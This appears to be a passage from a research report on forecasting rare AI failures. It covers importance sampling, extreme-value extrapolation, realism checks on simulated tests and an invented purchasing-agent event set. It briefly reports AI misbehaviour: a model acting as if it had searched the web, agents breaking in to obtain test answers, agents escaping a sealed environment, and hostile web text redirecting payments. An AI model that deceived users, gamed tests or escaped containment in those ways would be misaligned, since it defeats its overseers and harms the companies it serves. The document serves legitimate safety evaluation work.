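$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_0(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,D(x_i)$$

Here $p_0(x_i)$ is the probability of situation $x_i$ in ordinary traffic, $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the altered traffic, and $D(x_i)$ is 1 if the situation turns out to be dangerous and 0 otherwise.

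Suppose a car cuts in sharply in 0.1% of ordinary trips, and the tester raises this to 20%. Each simulated trip with a sharp cut-in then gets a weight of 0.001/0.2, or 0.005. If 10,000 simulated trips include 2,000 with a sharp cut-in, and 100 of those end in a crash, then sharp cut-ins cause an estimated 100 × 0.005/10,000 crashes per trip, or 5 per 100,000 trips. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling.

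The calculation is impossible without $p_0$. For a SAGE scenario, nobody knows how often an agent meets a misleading inspection summary and an impatient user at the same time. Even O'Kelly and colleagues learned only driver behavior from data and assumed the distributions of starting positions and speeds. They say the method can still find dangerous situations if the base distribution is wrong, though the estimated probability would no longer mean much.

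Later researchers have tried to make the simulated crashes more realistic. A simulator that imitates normal driving can still produce the wrong number of crashes because its training data contain so few. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a correction that adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of mistake until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. The correction assumes that crashes increase in proportion to the mistakes that cause them.

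*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) compares the simulated crashes with five years of Michigan data and reports that the mix of crash types and road layouts closely matches Ann Arbor's. The match would be weaker evidence if the researchers had used the same data for the correction. CrashSim, introduced in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), instead looks up real crashes that resemble the current traffic scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

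#### Real use as a base distribution for AI

AI developers can use records of how people use their products as a partial substitute. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers took random conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. Situations that are common in real use are therefore common in the test, and nobody has to estimate their frequency.

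The researchers used this to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. Over three model releases, 84% of the forecasts were right about whether a behavior would become more or less common, counting only behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real ones. One prediction was much further off, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 of GPT-5.4 using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, when the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the real one.

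For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation did better mainly where rates changed, which is where developers most need a forecast.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change files and other systems. In a test based on about 120,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, another model imitated the responses of the agent's tools. The base distribution also covers only past use, so it leaves out situations that arise when agents get new tools or new kinds of work. Generated scenarios can add these situations, but their rates would again be guesses.

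### Measuring coverage and realism

Generated scenarios can be useful for finding failures and testing safeguards even without occurrence rates. For those purposes, a tester needs to know how varied the scenarios are, whether they could happen, and which kinds of failure they miss.

#### Near duplicates

A simple measure of variety is the average distance between all pairs of scenarios:

$$D=\frac{2}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

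$S$ is the number of scenarios and $x_i$ is a list of numbers describing scenario $i$, for which Soleimani used the figures for growth, inflation and interest rates. The recessions that GPT-5.6-luna generated for different countries were about 1.6 apart when they came from the same prompt. Recessions for the same country were about 3 to 4 apart when they came from different prompts, so most of the variety came from the 30 prompts.

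For agent scenarios, a program can convert each text into numbers that represent its meaning and measure the distance between them. But moving the building-permit scenario to a hospital could greatly increase the distance without changing the failure. Testers should also compare what the agent does wrong and which safeguard should have stopped it. A large distance can also be a sign of errors. Llama's recessions were almost twice as far apart as GPT-5.6-luna's, but in about 90% of Llama's recessions, the stated changes contradicted its own figures.

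Near duplicates also make results look more certain than they are. In Bloom, a user can ask for 50 tests made from ten scenarios and four variations on each. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports 1,500 Petri audits, 100 for each of 15 types of failure, and warns that scores within a type tend to be alike. If $n$ tests fall into groups of $m$, and the correlation between scores in a group is $\rho$, they are worth roughly

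$$n_{eff}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, 1,500 audits would be worth about 138.

#### Incidents withheld from the generator

To find out what a generator misses, a tester can withhold some known incidents and measure recall, the share of them it produces anyway. A test of Bloom by Gupta and colleagues comes close to this. They instructed models to show ten unusual behaviors, and Bloom could tell these models from ordinary ones for nine of the behaviors. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. But Bloom's user has to name the behavior first, so the test doesn't measure whether Bloom can discover behaviors the user hasn't named.

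OpenAI's researchers tested retrospectively whether their automated audit of a simulated deployment could discover a new behavior. Using the browser as a calculator first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behavior.

A proper test would use incidents from after the generator's training cutoff, since the model may have read about earlier ones. For example, testers could check whether a generator with no information from after June 2026 writes a scenario in which agents break into another company to find the answers to a test. They should fix the number of scenarios in advance, because a large enough set will match almost anything. People who didn't write the scenarios should decide what counts as a match, and they should reject descriptions as vague as "an agent exceeds its authority."

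The samples will be small. If a generator reproduces 14 of 20 withheld incidents, its recall is 70%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 88%. The result also applies only to incidents like those that become public.

Comparing two generators gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure both have missed. Suppose one finds 60 kinds, the other finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. If they search independently, the second has found half of the first one's failures, so it has probably found half of all failures, and the total is about 100. Together they have found 80, which leaves about 20. But language models learn from much of the same text and probably miss many of the same failures, which would make the true total higher.

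#### Plausibility

Jia and colleagues had two students with backgrounds in artificial intelligence rate 160 of the generated scenarios for realism, tool design and whether they fit their category. In 95.9% of the ratings, the scenario scored at least 3 out of 5 ("acceptable") on all three criteria. That is a low threshold, and a building inspector would be a better judge of the permit scenario than either student.

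Rating scenarios one at a time can't show whether a set contains the right proportion of each kind. Every storm in an event set could be plausible even if far too many were Category 5. Experts may also reject scenarios because they are surprising. At the start of 2026, many would probably have dismissed the idea of agents sharing test answers on a German programming wiki. Testers could check for this bias by mixing real but little-known incidents into the set and counting how many the experts reject.

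Another approach is to show a judge a real transcript and a simulated one and ask which is real. If the judge can't tell, it will choose the simulated one half the time. In tests of whether coding agents cheat, Anthropic's research fellows raised this share from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code. In OpenAI's coding simulation, similar help raised it from 11.6% to 49.5%. However, OpenAI's judge was an AI model, and another judge, or an agent that can recognize tests, might notice different clues.

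Greater realism can also make a result harder to interpret. To make Petri's scenarios more realistic, Anthropic placed opportunities for misbehavior later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Some models then took less unprompted action, apparently because they overlooked or ignored the opportunity. Testers therefore need to check whether an agent noticed the opportunity before they count a run without misbehavior as good behavior.

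## Experiments that estimate the rate of rare failures

How often an AI agent causes harm depends partly on how often risky situations arise, which a tester can't learn by writing more scenarios. It also depends on how often the agent fails in those situations. A tester can measure this by running the agent repeatedly, but very rare failures would take an impractical number of runs. Since early 2025, researchers have tried two main ways around this. One measures how close a model comes to failing on each test query and extrapolates from the worst cases. The other samples from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration.

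### Two layers of chance

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It normally picks each token at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so it can refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. Chance therefore enters twice: in which situation arises, and in what the model does in it. If situation $x$ has probability $P(x)$, and the model fails in it with probability $p(x)$, then

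$$\text{failure rate}=\sum_x P(x)\,p(x)$$

Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query, $p(x)$, as the probability that a single randomly sampled answer to that query shows the behavior in question.

Two models with the same failure rate can need very different treatment. Suppose users send 1,000 different queries equally often. One model always fails on one query and never on the others, while a second fails one time in 1,000 on every query. Both fail on average once per 1,000 answers. The first model's developer has to find and fix the failure on a single query, whereas anyone can get the second model to fail by repeating any query often enough.

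A test that takes one answer per query can miss failures of the second kind. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. They first took one "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Then they sampled 10,000 random answers to each:

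| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counted toward Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% if even one answer in 10,000 was judged harmful, so the figure doesn't mean that most of the model's answers were harmful. The AI model that judged the answers may also have flagged some safe ones by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 on average, about 63% of requests that received only safe answers will appear to have a harmful one. But if the judge makes such mistakes equally often for every model, they can't explain most of Llama's result, because Olmo-3-7B's share was only 17.9%.

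### Extending a line from the worst test queries

Jones and colleagues wanted to use a small test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the much larger set of queries a model will receive in use. They assumed that both sets of queries come from the same distribution.

They first convert each query's elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with $p$. It is −2.63 when $p$ is one in a million and 0.37 when $p$ is one half. Let $S(\psi)$ be the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$. For the highest scores, the method treats the logarithm of this fraction as a straight line:

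$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set. To find the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, they set $S$ to $1/n$, solve for $\psi$, and convert the result back into a probability:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Here is an example with a line through two points instead of ten. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above one in 10,000. Then $a=-5.68$ and $b=-19.52$, and the line gives:

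| Share of queries above this level | Score $\psi$ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.0022 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 | Forecast |

Although no test query was likely to produce a failure, the worst of 100,000 queries should produce one about once in 60 attempts. This forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the second measured value were 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast probability would fall from 0.017 to 0.0027.

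The straight line comes from extreme value theory. The largest values in big samples from many distributions follow one of three standard patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, $\ln S$ is close to a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues chose this pattern partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the evidence for it is mainly that the forecasts work. The conversion to $\psi$ also keeps every forecast probability from exceeding 1, whereas the curves that Bloemendaal and colleagues fitted to short storm records had no comparable limit.

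#### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, intended to draw out harmful instructions. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Newer models have since superseded all of these.

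The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler "log-normal" method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they give developers false confidence. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. Larger test sets gave better forecasts.

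The researchers' method beat the log-normal method by a wider margin when they forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability would exceed a chosen threshold that hardly any test queries had reached. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 6 or 7, while the log-normal forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which a program can calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. A real failure can take many forms, so the researchers also ran a smaller but more realistic test, which required at least a million answers. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained the key information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability of a query eliciting that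 information would exceed one half.

A low elicitation probability for every query doesn't make a deployment safe. The chance of at least one failure when users send $n$ queries is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this overall chance from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

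None of these forecasts is a yearly rate, because the experiment has no information about how many such queries real users send each year.

#### Forecasts that were too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same kind of forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

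A forecast can be too low for two main reasons. The true curve may bend, so that the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, or the test set may lack a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. For example, if 0.32% of prompts are dangerous, a test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits them. Insurers' models had a similar gap before the 2011 Thai floods.

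A random error in the method usually has the opposite effect. The highest of 1,000 test scores might be one that occurs once in 500 tests or once in 5,000, but the method always treats it as occurring about once in 1,000. On average, this makes the forecast too high. That may be why Jones and colleagues found more forecasts that were too high than too low, but developers can't rely on it as a safety margin.

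### Making failures common and correcting for it

With ordinary sampling, estimating a failure probability of one in 10,000 to within about 10% takes roughly a million answers. Importance sampling can reduce this number. O'Kelly and colleagues used it to simulate dangerous traffic by changing the situations that a driverless car met, whereas Angell and colleagues keep the query fixed and change the model that answers it.

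Let $m(y)$ be the probability that the tested model gives answer $y$ to a query, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is the total probability of all the harmful answers. Now let $q(y)$ be the probability of the same answer under an altered model. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(y)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$p=\sum_y m(y)\,h(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{m(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)$$

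The second sum is the average value of $\frac{m(y)}{q(y)}h(y)$ when the answers come from the altered model. The tester can therefore sample $N$ answers from that model and calculate

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

The ratio $m(y_i)/q(y_i)$ is the weight of answer $y_i$. If the altered model gives an answer 500 times as often as the tested model does, that answer gets a weight of 1/500. The only condition is that the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can.

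Suppose there are only three possible answers:

| Answer | Tested model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9990 | 0.5 | Not needed |
| Harmful answer A | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

A sample of 100 answers from the altered model will contain about 50 harmful ones. With exactly 50, the estimate is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.001, which is the true rate. The number of harmful answers varies from sample to sample, so the estimate will typically be off by about 10%. The tested model would have about a 90% chance of giving no harmful answers in 100 attempts.

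Angell and colleagues used an altered version of each model that was less likely to refuse harmful requests. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to get matching estimates. For example, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 answers. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, each tested on 20 harmless but leading questions.

Angell and colleagues' check was less informative for rarer failures, because they drew the comparison figures from 10,000 ordinary answers per query. If the failure rate is one in 10,000, a sample that size contains one failure on average. They also report much smaller estimates, including 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, but they had no independent measurement precise enough to confirm a figure that small.

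### Failures that the altered model rarely produces

Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the altered model produces the wrong mix of failures. Suppose that in the example the altered model gives answer B with probability 0.4999 and answer A with probability only 0.0001. It still fails half the time, but 99% of samples of 100 answers will contain no A and give estimates close to 0.0002, a fifth of the true value. In the remaining samples, a single A has a weight of 8 and raises the estimate to about 0.08, which is 80 times too high. The average over many samples is still correct, but a tester normally has only one sample.

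Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express the problem as a formula for the variance of the estimate relative to the square of the true probability:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is how often the altered model fails, and $\chi^2$ measures how far its mix of failures differs from the tested model's mix. In the original example, $r$ is 0.5 and $\chi^2$ is zero, so the standard error with 100 answers is 10% of the true value. With the bad mix, $\chi^2$ is about 3,200 and the standard error is about 800%, compared with about 316% for ordinary sampling.

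To keep both terms small, Yang and colleagues alter the model in many small steps. Each step makes the failure more likely, but a penalty limits how far the altered model departs from the original. The program strengthens the penalty when the weights in its latest sample become too uneven. This check covers only the failures it has sampled, so if the altered model never produces a certain kind of failure, the weights may still look even and the estimate will be too low.

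The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events in short texts. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular word, which let the researchers verify very small probabilities. At each point in a text, the model's token probabilities include the chance that the chosen word comes next. By adding up these chances over many texts, the researchers could precisely measure a probability of one in a billion without waiting for the word to appear.

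For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method needed on average over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling in the settings that were easiest to verify, including the computing used to build the altered model. For the smaller of the two models tested, 128 answers were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. The method was less efficient than ordinary sampling for common events. It needed roughly 60 times as much computing when the event was three common words appearing in a set order, which had a probability of about 0.26%.

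These are the lowest probabilities verified in any of the experiments described here. But the models were small, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the texts were at most 50 tokens long. The appearance of a word is also much easier to define than a harmful action.

#### Measuring whether fine-tuning worked

Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further on selected examples) to make a failure rarer. If it works, the remaining failures may be too rare to count. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied this problem with versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code. In one task, the model had to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures, either before or after fine-tuning, so the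 counts couldn't show whether fine-tuning had helped.

The researchers reverse the effect of the fine-tuning by increasing amounts to create a series of altered models. They choose one that fails fairly often and sample 1,024 answers from it. From the token probabilities of the failures, they estimate how quickly the failure rate changes from one model to the next, then extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model. In the secret-token task, the chosen model was 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model, and 124 of its 1,024 answers failed. If each step back divided the rate by 5, the fine-tuned model would fail about 1.7 times in 100,000. Dividing by 4 instead would give about 5.9 in 100,000, so a modest error in this factor changes the estimate more than threefold.

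Thirty-seven of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of rates that the researchers had measured directly, sometimes from hundreds of thousands of answers. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000.

The researchers also applied importance sampling to the same answers. In 12 cases, the model had to write a whole function, so it could fail in several ways. The table shows five of these cases. Coverage is the share of directly observed failures whose code also appeared among the altered model's failures.

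| Coverage | Extrapolated rate ÷ measured rate | Importance sampling rate ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

When coverage was low, importance sampling estimates ranged from about 1% of the measured rate to 11 times that rate. Extrapolation was more accurate in those cases but less accurate when coverage was high. A tester can't calculate coverage without the many runs that direct measurement takes, but can compare the two estimates. In the first row they differ by a factor of 100, which would be a good reason to distrust at least one of them.

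### Choosing which queries to sample again

A tester can use repeated sampling to find failures without estimating every failure rate precisely. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) asked which prompts should be sampled more after a quick first test. They sampled five answers to each of 5,694 prompts, then 150 new answers to each in a separate run.

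For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers was almost the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the average failure rate, though not to find all the prompts responsible for it.

The researchers trained a program on only the first run to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts it ranked as riskiest contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B, compared with 10% for a random choice. A simple rule of sampling more answers to prompts that resemble those that have already failed worked almost as well for Qwen. The 10% of prompts selected by this rule contained 24% of the hidden failures.

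About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top 10%, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score doesn't show that a prompt is safe. As with red-teaming, the failure rate among the selected prompts can't be used to estimate the rate among all prompts.

### Training a model to fail predictably

AI developers can change a model to make its failures easier to forecast, which hurricane modelers can't do with hurricanes. Schwarzer and Niekum train models to make the straight-line forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for real use. They then use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the larger set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

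Training could make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In an experiment with a language model that had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 under one version of the training, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the training therefore applies a correction to a task only if the correction would lower that task's risk.

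With this restriction, training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training to reduce leaks reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both made the worst leaks far less likely. But the measurement looked only at the first token of each reply, so the training could have taught the model to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of the model. The password appeared in 388 replies before training and in none afterward.

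Schwarzer and Niekum also trained a simple agent that moves through a grid toward a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the grids had many traps, so a test set of 96 usually contained none of these. The new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to perform the task well. After a further statistical correction to the forecasts, the new method reduced the error by a factor of 52 and ordinary training by a factor of 26.

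### From single answers to agents

Of these studies, only the grid experiment used an agent that takes many steps. Jones, Angell, Yang, Reichherzer, Broadwater and their co-authors measured single answers, although Yang and colleagues cite the risk of an agent deleting a company's database as a reason for their work. The agent in the grid was a small neural network in a simple artificial world, with no browser, files or payment account, so the experiment is weak evidence about the AI agents that companies use.

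Extrapolation takes much more computation with agents. A program can use a model's token probabilities to calculate the probability that the model produces a fixed sentence, even when that probability is tiny. There is no similar calculation for the probability that an agent deletes important data by any possible route, so the tester has to run each task repeatedly. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would require 100,000 runs, and a task on which the agent fails once in 10,000 runs would still probably show no failures.

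Angell and colleagues explain how to extend importance sampling to several turns. The tester multiplies the weights for all of the model's turns:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{m(y_t\mid \text{earlier turns})}{q(y_t\mid \text{earlier turns})}$$

The replies of users and tools don't affect the weight, as long as they respond the same way to both models. But small differences between the models' action probabilities multiply over a long task. If the altered agent makes each of 100 actions 10% more likely, the weight changes by a factor of about 14,000. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. A long task also gives the altered agent many more ways to miss an important kind of failure. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. An altered agent would therefore need a well-sealed environment, though OpenAI's agents escaped from one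 in July 2026.

### When real queries differ from test queries

Both main methods need a suitable set of test queries for their results to apply to real use. Importance sampling can give an accurate estimate for one query without any assumption about the others. But to forecast a deployment's failures from such estimates, the tester has to assume, as Jones and colleagues do, that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

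Estimated elicitation probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude when Angell and colleagues tested reworded versions of harmful requests. They had a separate AI model rewrite 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past the tested models' safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewrite.

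Suppose users choose equally often among those 26 wordings, and all but the riskiest have the same low probability as the original. The average probability would be 0.28/26, or about 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. Estimating the original wording's probability more precisely would not reduce this error.

The example is extreme because it uses the worst of 25 rewrites, but ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern. Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests with the original wording and to 61% with the riskiest rewrite of each.

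They also used elicitation probabilities from one group of queries to predict the highest ones in another. If a fraction $F(\tau)$ of test queries have an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, then the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

The predictions were accurate, but the researchers split all 7,725 rewrites at random, using 30% for testing and 70% as the new queries. Each request had 25 rewrites, so almost every request would have had some in both groups. The result therefore supports predictions about new wordings of requests already tested, but is little evidence about new kinds of request.

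Broadwater and Broadwater used a stricter split that kept prompts with the same intent together. Their program therefore had to rank prompts with intents it had not seen in training, though all the prompts came from one benchmark.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested a change in the distribution directly. In the password experiment, they took the test prompts only from the mildest group and forecast the results for the more aggressive ones. Before training, the squared error more than quadrupled, from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same split greatly reduced the error, but it required examples of the aggressive prompts, which a developer wouldn't have for an attack that nobody has thought of.

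They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their extreme values. So a developer could confirm that test queries closely resemble real ones on average but miss the rare queries that cause most of the harm.

Real conversations, like those that OpenAI's researchers replayed to test new models, would be a better source of test queries than prompts written by another AI model. A tester could measure elicitation probabilities on a random sample of these conversations and extrapolate from the highest values. The sample would include the different ways people word their requests, in roughly the proportions found in real use. But like any record of past use, it would leave out new attacks and new kinds of work.

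## Where the transfer to AI agents breaks down

Even a very precise failure rate fills only one column of an event set for AI agents. A tester also needs to know how often risky situations arise, whether other safeguards would stop the failure, and how much harm it would cause.

### An event set for a purchasing agent

Suppose a company has an AI agent that buys office supplies and spare parts. The agent reads employees' requests, compares sellers' websites, places orders and pays for them. It handles 100,000 tasks a year. All numbers in this example are invented.

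A loss can start in three ways. An employee's order may be ambiguous, for example if "20 toner" could mean 20 cartridges or 20 cartons. A tool may give the agent faulty data, such as a wrong price. Or a seller's web page may contain hostile text that tells the agent to pay into a different account. The company loses money only if the agent misses the problem and an automatic order check misses it too:

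| Starting condition | Rate per million tasks (invented) | Chance that the agent misses it (invented) | Chance that the order check misses it (invented) | Failures per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous order | 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Faulty tool output | 500 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Hostile text | 100 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

The last column is the product of the other three. The figures for the order check apply only to cases the agent has already missed, and these may be harder to catch than average.

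An employee also reviews each day's purchases. The reviewer misses 5% of the failures that start with an ambiguous order, 10% of those from a faulty tool and 20% of those from hostile text. An ambiguous order costs $500 in return fees if the reviewer catches it and $5,000 in useless toner otherwise. A faulty tool costs $8,000 a day, and the fault lasts 20 working days if the reviewer misses it. An attacker takes as much as possible, but the bank blocks the agent's payments beyond $20,000 a day or $200,000 a month.

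With a monthly limit of $K$ and daily losses of $S_1$ to $S_N$, the company loses

$$L=\min(K,\ S_1+\dots+S_N)$$

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate how much a customer with a usage cap can cost a software company. A faulty tool that the reviewer misses costs 20 × $8,000, or $160,000, which is below the monthly limit of $200,000. Hostile text could cost 20 × $20,000, or $400,000, but the limit reduces this to $200,000.

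At 100,000 tasks a year, the yearly rates are a tenth of the rates per million tasks. Adding them up from the largest loss gives the exceedance curve:

| Event (all figures follow from invented numbers) | Loss ($) | Yearly rate | Rate × loss ($) | Rate of losses at least this large | Return period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text, reviewer misses it | 200,000 | 0.004 | 800 | 0.004 | 250 |
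| Faulty tool, reviewer misses it | 160,000 | 0.020 | 3,200 | 0.024 | 42 |
| Hostile text, reviewer catches it | 20,000 | 0.016 | 320 | 0.040 | 25 |
| Faulty tool, reviewer catches it | 8,000 | 0.180 | 1,440 | 0.220 | 4.5 |
| Ambiguous order, reviewer misses it | 5,000 | 0.100 | 500 | 0.320 | 3.1 |
| Ambiguous order, reviewer catches it | 500 | 1.900 | 950 | 2.220 | 0.45 |

The average annual loss is $7,210. Ambiguous orders account for 90% of the incidents but only 20% of that loss. Faulty tools that the reviewer misses account for less than 1% of the incidents and 44% of it.

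A tester who picked 100 incidents at random from this event set would have only about one chance in six of including the worst one. It is better to take scenarios from each band of return periods:

| Return period | Test scenario |
|---|---|
| Under 1 year | An employee orders "20 toner" |
| 1 to 10 years | A price tool confuses the price of one item with the price of a box |
| 10 to 100 years | The same tool fails, and the reviewer's daily summary looks normal |
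| Over 100 years | A web page gives the agent new bank details for a regular supplier, and the daily summary looks normal |

The tester can run the first two scenarios from the start many times. The worst event happens about once in 25 million tasks, so for the last scenario the tester has to assume the earlier safeguards have failed and check whether the bank's limit holds.

This improves on a list of alarming cases because the tester knows roughly what each scenario represents. But it depends on the invented numbers, and an actual company would have trouble replacing them with real ones.

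### A new version can void the rates

The chance that the agent misses a problem is specific to a particular model. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are dated June 9 and September 1, 2026, 84 days apart. The next version arrived 69 days later, on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In 84 days, the invented company would expect about 0.5 incidents of any kind on average and have a 60% chance of seeing none. Even if 1,000 such companies pooled their records, they would expect only about one case of the worst event before the model changed.

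The pace of AI improvement may be increasing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

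Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump instead of a general acceleration. A jump would be at least as bad for an event set as a general acceleration, because its size would be hard to predict from past changes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the acceleration could compound as better models speed up research further. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment.

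Many failure rates will fall as models improve, but others may rise. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or invent inputs. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

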